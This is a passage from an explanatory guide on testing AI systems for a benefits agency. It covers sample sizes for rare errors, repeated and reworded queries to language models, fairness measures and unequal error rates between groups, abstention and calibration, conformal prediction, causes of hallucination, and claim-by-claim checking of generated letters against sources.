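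Rare cases make this worse. Suppose the agency investigates 300 of the 9,415 claims that the system did not flag and finds no fraud. Under the rule, the fraud rate among the unflagged claims could still be as high as 1%. That would be 94 missed frauds, and the system would have caught only about half of all fraud. In the example it missed 10, but the agency could not tell 10 missed frauds from 94 with this sample. To lower the limit to about 19, it would have to investigate 1,500 unflagged claims and find no fraud.

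The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for the side effects of drugs. If only 50 of the test claimants are food couriers and the system makes no errors on them, its true error rate for couriers could still be 6%, so comparing error rates between groups takes a much larger sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly someone looked.

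Most testers cannot run enough tests to demonstrate a very low error rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that some language models had no failures in 100,000 runs on certain question templates. By the rule of three, demonstrating "five nines" (99.999% reliability) would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A fraud-scoring system usually gives the same record the same score. Language models normally select their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. A small change in the question's wording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

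In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 18 current models. Their test has 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each question to each model six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. By this measure the same five models averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%.

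On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it got wrong only on some tries. A single run can easily miss these intermittent errors. Errors also depended on how a question was worded. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group of four questions, it usually erred on only one of them and got the other three right every time. A tester who had asked only one of the four, chosen at random, would have missed such a fault three times out of four.

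These figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. They withheld 432 of the 544 questions from publication to reduce the risk that later models learn the answers in training.

In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), each model's total score varied by at most 1.6 percentage points across five runs of the whole test. This doesn't prove that the models answered consistently, because a model could get different questions wrong each time and still have a similar total.

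Before the agency lets a language model answer claimants, it should therefore run an acceptance test that repeats and rewords questions. It might take 50 common questions, write four versions of each and run every version five times. Some versions should change a detail that alters the answer, such as a decision letter that arrived late. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A question passes only if all 20 answers are right. The test yields 1,000 answers but covers only 50 questions, so by the rule of three, a model with a perfect result could still fail on up to about 6% of the questions that claimants might ask.

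The agency has to run this test with the settings it will use later. Gemini 4 Carbon got 81% of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam* fully right at high reasoning effort and 63% at low effort, which uses far less computation. Providers also replace their models. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired one of the models they had used to select questions and redirected requests for it to a successor. A deployer whose model is replaced needs to repeat the acceptance test, even if its own software and instructions have not changed.

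## Finding and reducing unequal errors between groups

A system's error rate can differ widely between groups of people, and the overall rate doesn't show this. The benefits agency's system wrongly flags 495 of 9,900 honest claims, or 5%. Suppose 792 of those honest claims come from food couriers, and the system flags 158 of them. Its false positive rate is then 20% for couriers and 3.7% for everyone else, so an honest courier is more than five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The agency can see this only if it counts the errors for each group separately. It then has to find the cause, because a remedy that fixes one cause may not fix another.

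### Where unequal errors come from

The provider may have trained the model on too few couriers. If the training data contain hardly any honest people with forty small payments a month, the model may treat that pattern as a sign of fraud. More data on couriers would help.

More data will not help if the past decisions it records were biased, because the model will learn to repeat them. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, part of a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a hiring tool trained on a company's previous successful hires. Those hires were all men in their mid to late 40s, so the tool could put all other applicants at a disadvantage.

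Records can also be more complete for one group than for another. Suppose a group of 1,000 couriers and a group of 1,000 office workers each commit 50 frauds, and investigators check 40% of the couriers but only 10% of the office workers. They will find about 20 frauds among the couriers and 5 among the office workers. If the provider counts everyone else as honest, the model will learn to rate couriers as four times as risky. Unequal measurement affects inputs too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening was a significant predictor. Screening marks people who use a lot of health care but does not affect strokes, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

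Finally, the provider may train the model to predict something easy to measure instead of what the deployer wants to know. An agency that wants to find deliberate fraud might train its model on overpayments, which are common among honest people with irregular hours. Researchers call this label bias, and the best-known example comes from American health care.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

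Many US health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital. It compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

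If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

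The software had no information about race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in it. A hospital that tested the software by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

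To see how much the prediction target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since the highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

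Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Human overseers in a later European experiment also followed discriminatory advice about as readily as fair advice.

### Measures of fairness

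Once the agency knows how many people the system flags in each group and how many of those flags are correct, it can compare the groups in several ways. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four of the measures below. Equal opportunity, a weaker form of error rate balance, appears in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*.

| Measure | What must be the same in every group |
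|---|---|
| Calibration | The share of people with a given score who really are cases |
| Predictive parity | Precision |
| Error rate balance, or equalised odds | The false positive rate and sensitivity |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity |
| Statistical parity, or demographic parity | The share of people flagged |

A system can rarely satisfy all of these together, although each sounds reasonable. Suppose the agency screens 1,000 self-employed claimants, of whom 20% commit fraud, and 1,000 employees, of whom 5% do. The system has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

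| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 50 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Honest claims | 800 | 950 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 24% | 13.5% |

The system has error rate balance, but a flag on an employee is much less likely to be right than a flag on a self-employed person. If the system still flagged 95 honest employees, it would have to catch 190 frauds to raise precision among employees to 67%, and there are only 50. It could instead reach 67% by catching 40 frauds and flagging only 20 honest employees, a false positive rate of 2.1%. Precision would then be equal, but honest self-employed people would be almost five times as likely to be flagged as honest employees.

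### Why the measures conflict

This conflict was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

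Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. Rearranging the formula for precision gives:

false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates and sensitivities cannot both be equal. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same precision and sensitivity, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

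*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, whatever the threshold. It sets three conditions. First, within each group, 20% of the people with a score of 20% must be cases, and likewise for every other score. Second, people who are cases must have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who are not cases must also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

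A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its fraudulent claims and *x* the average score of its honest ones. Calibrated scores must average out to the base rate, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which gives:

*x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 0.25 for the self-employed claimants and about 0.05 for employees. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the system predicts every claim correctly and with certainty. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies when people assign the scores.

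The proofs take the base rates as given, but unequal measurement can distort them. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending in this setting as future arrest. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

### Choosing a measure by the harm at stake

The agency cannot make every measure equal between groups, so it should decide which inequality would do the most harm. When a flag stops someone's rent money, false positives harm honest claimants, so the agency should compare false positive rates. When the output offers a benefit, such as a place in a care programme, errors harm the people the system misses, so sensitivity matters more. Precision and calibration matter when staff use the score to decide how hard to investigate. If most flags are right for the self-employed but fewer are right for employees,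 a handler who learns to trust flags from self-employed cases will be too suspicious of employees.

Statistical parity suits decisions where equal proportions are a legal or organisational goal, as Chouldechova notes for employment and university admissions. It suits fraud screening badly because it can require flagging many honest people. In the example, the system flags 24% of the self-employed. To flag the same share of employees, it would have to flag at least 190 honest employees, even if it caught every fraud.

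The limits the agency sets before testing should include the largest gap in error rates between groups that it will accept. If the system flags 20 of 100 honest couriers and 10 of 100 other honest claimants, the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. With 400 people in each group and the same rates, it would probably be between 5 and 15 points.

### Remedies and what they cost

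Better data or a better target removes the cause of the bias, so the provider should try these first. Both are often slow and expensive, because someone has to collect new cases or link the system's records to better outcomes. Choosing between targets may take less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examined the health-cost problem and found that a balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of three targets. A new target can have its own faults. For instance, a count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses.

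Reweighting makes some training cases count more than others. If couriers make up 8% of claimants but only 0.5% of the training claims, each courier's claim needs about 17 times the weight of any other. This is easy to do but adds no information, and a wrong label on a courier's claim also counts about 17 times as much. Reweighting can also shift the bias to other groups, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

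The provider can also add a training constraint that makes error rates more equal but reduces accuracy somewhat. To do this, the provider must know which group each training case belongs to. The constraint also needs a limit on total errors, because a system can make error rates equal by treating everyone badly. If the agency's system flagged 20% of honest claimants in every group, couriers would no longer be worse off than others, but 1,485 more honest people would be under suspicion.

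The agency can set a different threshold for each group without changing the model. Suppose it raises the threshold for couriers from 60 to 75, and the number of honest couriers flagged falls from 158 to 40. The agency will also miss more fraud among couriers, and it will treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

The law often forbids separate thresholds for groups defined by race or sex. American employers may not set different cut-off scores in employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Britain, an organisation generally cannot justify direct discrimination by race or sex, even if its aim is good. Being a courier is not a protected characteristic, so a separate threshold for couriers may be lawful. If most couriers belong to one ethnic minority, keeping a single threshold could amount to indirect discrimination unless the agency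 can justify it. An agency therefore needs legal advice before it sets group thresholds.

After any of these changes, the agency should repeat the whole test on fresh claims and compare all the groups, including those that had no problem before.

### Language models that screen job applicants

A language model can screen applications without any training on an employer's past hires, so its biases come from its developer's data and training methods. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with pairs of invented American candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. For 24,024 pairs, each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

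GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of these results are weak after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

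A small average gap can hide many inconsistent decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, 15% of the total, although only the name had changed. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but a candidate could still lose an interview because of a name.

The result also depends on the task. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six downloadable models with differently worded job advertisements. Assertive wording lowered the scores that the models gave to women, and wording about cooperation partly reversed the effect. Wording that hinted at exclusion strongly lowered the scores of non-White candidates. Gao and colleagues used only names, but these models received an explicit label for the candidate's group, and that label was the main cause of the bias. An employer therefore has to test the model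 it will use with its own advertisements and instructions.

Bias in hiring tools can lead to lawsuits. Gao and colleagues report that almost all of the largest American companies use Workday's screening software, and that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. In Britain, the employer is liable under the Equality Act even if the bias comes from a supplier's tool, according to *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters.

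### Why leaving out race or sex is not enough

Withholding race or sex from a system is a sensible precaution, but it rarely removes the bias, because other inputs, such as a postcode, a first name or a gap in employment, carry much of the same information. The health-cost algorithm's scores favoured White patients even though it never received patients' race.

Testing for bias usually requires information that the model should not have, because testers cannot calculate a false positive rate for women without knowing which claimants are women. Using pairs of invented candidates who differ in one detail avoids this problem, but only shows whether the model reacts to that detail. It would not show that the agency's system penalises irregular income, which may be more common among women.

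The simplest way to get the demographic data needed to check for bias is to ask people. Most of the recruitment tools that the ICO looked at put an optional question about demographics at the end of the application, and employers used the answers only to monitor for bias. People who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, so the employer should also compare the two groups' results. Guessing someone's race from a name or photograph is less reliable, and Cloisters warns that an AI system may well get it wrong.

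European data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added by the July 2026 amendments, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception covers the "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

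Providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must record why they needed the data, pseudonymise it, limit its reuse, control and record who has access, and keep it from other parties. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These conditions may make outside audits difficult, and a provider cannot use deleted data to check whether a bias has come back.

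The article extends the same permission to deployers, such as the benefits agency, and to providers of other AI systems, but only for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The extension does not require them to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The digital rights group EDRi still argues, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data.

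### The duty to check

The public sector equality duty has long required British public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups, before they adopt it. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The court had no evidence of bias, but it ruled that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased.

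The force pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people also misidentify faces, and that reviewing matches does not show whether the software is biased. The supplier had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the police could not pass their duty on to a supplier. It also held that the duty applied during the force's trial of the software, since a trial is when a public body most needs this information.

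A police officer examined 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. In total, 208 were false, and the share was 66% for men and 82% for women. About 98.5% of the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European", which leaves three people from other groups. Whether three is a small number depends on how many people from those groups walked past the cameras. If they made up 5% of the crowd, the software wrongly flagged them about a quarter as often as white north Europeans, but if they made up 0.5%, it wrongly flagged them about three times as often. The force could not tell what their share was because it deleted the images of people who triggered no alert. A force can measure the error rates without keeping those images by asking volunteers of known sex and ethnicity to walk past the cameras.

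Many employers have not fully checked their tools either. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Its *Key findings* state that many had not fully assessed whether their automated hiring was fair or led to discrimination, and that only a few regularly reviewed the outcomes for bias. The employers took part voluntarily, so others may well be doing worse. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) calls on employers to test regularly for bias, and recommends that they ask developers about their own tests and consider monthly reviews. Sixteen organisations have committed to acting on the ICO's recommendations.

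One employer in the ICO's report used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates green, amber or red. The ICO found no evidence that the employer regularly checked the ratings for bias or recorded how often recruiters hired someone with a red rating. Such a record would help only if some candidates with red ratings reached an interview. The employer could interview a random sample of these candidates without telling the interviewers their ratings, and compare how often the tool had rejected suitable people from each group.

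## Letting the system decline to answer

Most classification systems return an answer for every case, even when the case lacks the information they need. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* describes a model that uses police notes to identify the relationship between the people in a case. Because some notes don't mention the relationship, the model gives no answer when its confidence in the most likely answer is below a threshold, such as 70%. Abstaining prevents errors only if the system's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right.

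### Calibration

Calibration, which also served as a measure of fairness between groups, means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose the benefits agency uses a second model to read monthly pay from payslips. To test its calibration, the agency takes payslips that staff have already read, groups them by the model's confidence, and counts the correct readings in each group. If the model gets 970 of 1,000 payslips right where its confidence is about 97%, it is calibrated in that range. If it gets only 900 right, it is overconfident, and the agency should treat "97%" as 90%, a correction called recalibration. The groups have to be large, because 3 errors in 100 payslips could come from a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 8.5%.

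A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If the model gave every payslip a confidence of 95% and got 95% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the agency could not tell from those scores which payslips to check.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a misread payslip costs 1,000 on average, including the harm to the claimant, and a staff check costs 50. If the chance of error is 3%, accepting the model's reading costs 30 on average, which is less than the check. If the chance is 10%, accepting it costs 100. The two options cost the same when the chance of error is 5% (50 ÷ 1,000), so the agency should automate only below that level.

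Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to determine which side of the limit each case is on, not its exact probability. But the rule works badly if the probabilities are far off, according to research cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

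The calculation also assumes that the person who checks is always right. If staff misread 2% of the payslips they check, each check costs 50 + 20 = 70 on average, and the limit rises to 7%.

Under this rule, unflagged claims can be paid without a check, but a person should check every fraud flag. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so if a missed fraud also costs 1,000, paying them without a check costs about 1 per claim. About 85% of the flags are wrong, so if wrongly stopping someone's benefit costs 1,000, stopping it automatically would cost about 850 per flag.

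### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the answered cases. The table shows this for 10,000 payslips, assuming that staff correctly read those the system declines.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Misread among answered | Error rate among answered | Checked by staff | Total cost |
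|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 484 | 4.8% | 0 | 484,000 |
| 80% | 94% | 244 | 2.6% | 600 | 274,000 |
| 95% | 80% | 90 | 1.1% | 2,000 | 190,000 |
| 99% | 60% | 30 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 230,000 |

The 95% threshold is the cheapest of the four, as the cost rule predicts. Raising it to 99% would save 60,000 by preventing 60 more errors, but the extra 2,000 checks would cost 100,000.

A provider can make almost any system look accurate by having it answer only the easiest cases. A deployer should therefore ask for the coverage (the share of cases the system answers) whenever a provider quotes an error rate.

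### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the cut-off with a statistical guarantee. It requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

Suppose a model sorts the agency's letters into types, such as appeals, complaints and changes of address. For each letter, the software will produce a shortlist of possible types, and the agency accepts that 10% of the shortlists will lack the right one. The agency first takes 999 letters that staff have already sorted correctly and that the provider did not use in training. Each letter's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true type, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The agency sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the 900th as the cut-off, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900.

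Suppose the 900th score is 0.7. For each new letter, the software shortlists every type the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If a letter is 90% likely to be an appeal and 10% likely to be a complaint, only "appeal" makes the shortlist, and the system can file the letter. If the probabilities are 55% and 40%, both types make the shortlist and a person decides. A person also decides if the shortlist is empty.

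The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new letter comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. When it is, the true type is on the shortlist. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the shortlists will be longer and leave more work for staff.

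The guarantee applies to all letters together, including those that go to a person. If 600 of 1,000 letters have a shortlist of one, and all 100 failures are among them, the system will misfile 17% of the letters it handles alone. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 999 letters that the agency might have drawn. For any one set, the true figure will usually be between 88% and 92%.

The shortlist can be much less reliable for some groups of letters than it is on average. If a tenth of the letters are handwritten, the shortlist could include the right type for only 54% of them and 94% of the others, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The agency can calculate a separate cut-off for handwritten letters if it has enough of them with known types. But *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that no method can give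 a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions.

The guarantee can also fail if incoming cases change over time, which is known as drift. The calibration cases must come from the setting where the system is in use, according to *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*. If the agency introduces a new appeal form that the model often mistakes for a complaint, new letters will tend to have higher scores than the original 999, and more than 10% of the shortlists will lack the right type. The agency then needs to set a new cut-off using a fresh sample of letters.

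### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to how developers train and score language models.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so if the text doesn't contain a person's birthday, the model can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates.

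They also prove that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of errors in the text the model generates is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. This holds when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for each birthday, and when the model is roughly calibrated, as models tend to be after the first stage.

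A simpler estimate applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many similar facts do not appear at all. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score, so developers who select models by these scores end up with models that guess.

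Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, because a guess with a 75% chance of being right then gains nothing on average (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0).

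*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for hallucinations. It cites evidence that human raters, whose judgements guide later training, prefer answers that agree with them, and a proof that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. A model can still avoid hallucinating by declining the questions it cannot answer.

### Estimating a language model's confidence

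The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it, but models often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared stated confidence with the probability the model assigned internally to the words of its answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, 91% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The figure for internal probability was 37%. Internal probability was the better guide for most of the models tested, but some providers do not disclose it.

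Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If it gives a different date each time, it probably lacks the information. The software has to compare meaning, not wording, since "two weeks" and "14 days" are the same answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The share of questions answered dropped from about 99% to 70%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 28% to 13%. The version that abstained would score lower on a test that counts only right answers.

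Asking the model the same question repeatedly does not reveal an error that it makes every time, such as an outdated deadline that it copies from an old leaflet. Catching such an error requires checking individual statements against reliable sources.

Telling a model how cautious to be is an unreliable way to control abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models that were told to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they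 had declined every question.

The agency can instead have separate software apply the threshold to recalibrated confidence. Moon found that this gave more control, but the advantage did not reliably carry over to a different set of questions, so the agency has to recalibrate on questions from its own claimants.

### Results for current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

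The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, while the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate above 50%. The rate does not measure how much a model knows, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

The net score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, which suits few real uses. At the agency's costs of 1,000 per error and 50 per check, 100 such questions would cost about 12,450 if Claude Fable 5.2 answered them and staff handled those it did not fully answer, compared with 5,000 if staff answered all 100. Most claimants' questions are probably easier than these, but the agency has to test that.

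Newer models are not always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on this test although it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Web search reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. In *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult test of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

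### Declining too often

A system that declines too readily leaves out questions it would have answered correctly. Moon's small models got between 35% and 61% of questions right when they had to answer every one, so a 91% abstention rate meant withholding many correct answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models that declined these questions most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts.

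Every declined case also adds to staff workload. If each payslip takes ten minutes to check, the 2,000 that the model passes on will take 333 hours. If staff have only 200 hours, they will either rush the checks or keep claimants waiting, and the assumed cost of 50 per check will be too low.

The declined cases may also come mostly from one group, and the system may still make more errors on the cases it answers for that group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that declining to answer can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy improves. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 payslips belong to food couriers, and the agency sets the threshold at 95%.

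| | Couriers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Misread if the model answers all | 80 (8%) | 404 (4.5%) |
| Passed to staff | 500 (50%) | 1,500 (17%) |
| Misread among those answered | 50 of 500 (10%) | 40 of 7,500 (0.5%) |

Abstention cuts the overall error rate from 4.8% to 1.1%, but raises it from 8% to 10% among the couriers' payslips that the model still answers. The model is overconfident about couriers' payslips, which a calibration test on all payslips would not reveal. Couriers are also three times as likely as other claimants to wait for a person. The agency should therefore test calibration and coverage separately for each group. Until the provider has improved the model for couriers, staff should read all couriers' payslips, because a 10% error rate is twice the limit set by the cost rule. This adds 500 checks, and the agency needs enough staff to keep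 them from delaying couriers' payments.

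## Checking generated text against sources

A language model that withholds low-confidence answers can still write a letter that confidently gives an outdated appeal deadline. Checking each letter against the current rules would reveal the error, and software can do much of the checking. The same method suits any text that people will act on, such as a patient leaflet or a court filing.

### From the sources to the finished letter

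Suppose the agency's model has to tell the cleaner how to appeal against the suspension of her benefit. The agency first restricts the sources to the current benefit rules and her file, which excludes old leaflets and the open web. The model can still draw on its training even when instructed to use only these sources, so the later steps have to check everything it writes.

The software then retrieves passages from the permitted documents. Some search methods rank passages by the words they share with the question, others by similarity of meaning. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight combinations of search method and model on questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. On data protection, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained an unsupported claim when the software searched by words, and 36% when it searched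 by meaning. For GPT-4, the figures were 31% by words and 20% by meaning. The agency therefore has to test the combination it will use.

The model then drafts a sentence: "You can appeal within 60 days of the date of this letter, and if you win we will pay the missing benefit within two weeks." Software splits the draft into single claims that make sense on their own. It has to keep qualifiers, because without "if you win" the promise of payment becomes unconditional. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system in which the splitting model receives only the draft, so the sources cannot influence the wording of the claims.

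Models are good at splitting text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misstated the original, and another 13 made sense only in context.

The software now matches each claim to a passage and checks whether the passage supports it.

| Claim in the draft | What the rules contain | Result |
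|---|---|---|
| The cleaner can appeal within 60 days | A 60-day limit | Supported |
| The 60 days start on the date of the letter | They start when she receives it | Contradicted |
| If she wins, the agency will pay within two weeks | Nothing about payment times | Unsupported |

The agency keeps the first claim, corrects the second, and removes the third or marks it for a member of staff. It then repeats the check, since a correction can add a new error. The system in *Retromorphic Testing* compares each claim with short passages of the source and then with the whole source, which helps when an exception appears several pages from the rule. The system flags the entire answer if a single claim fails.

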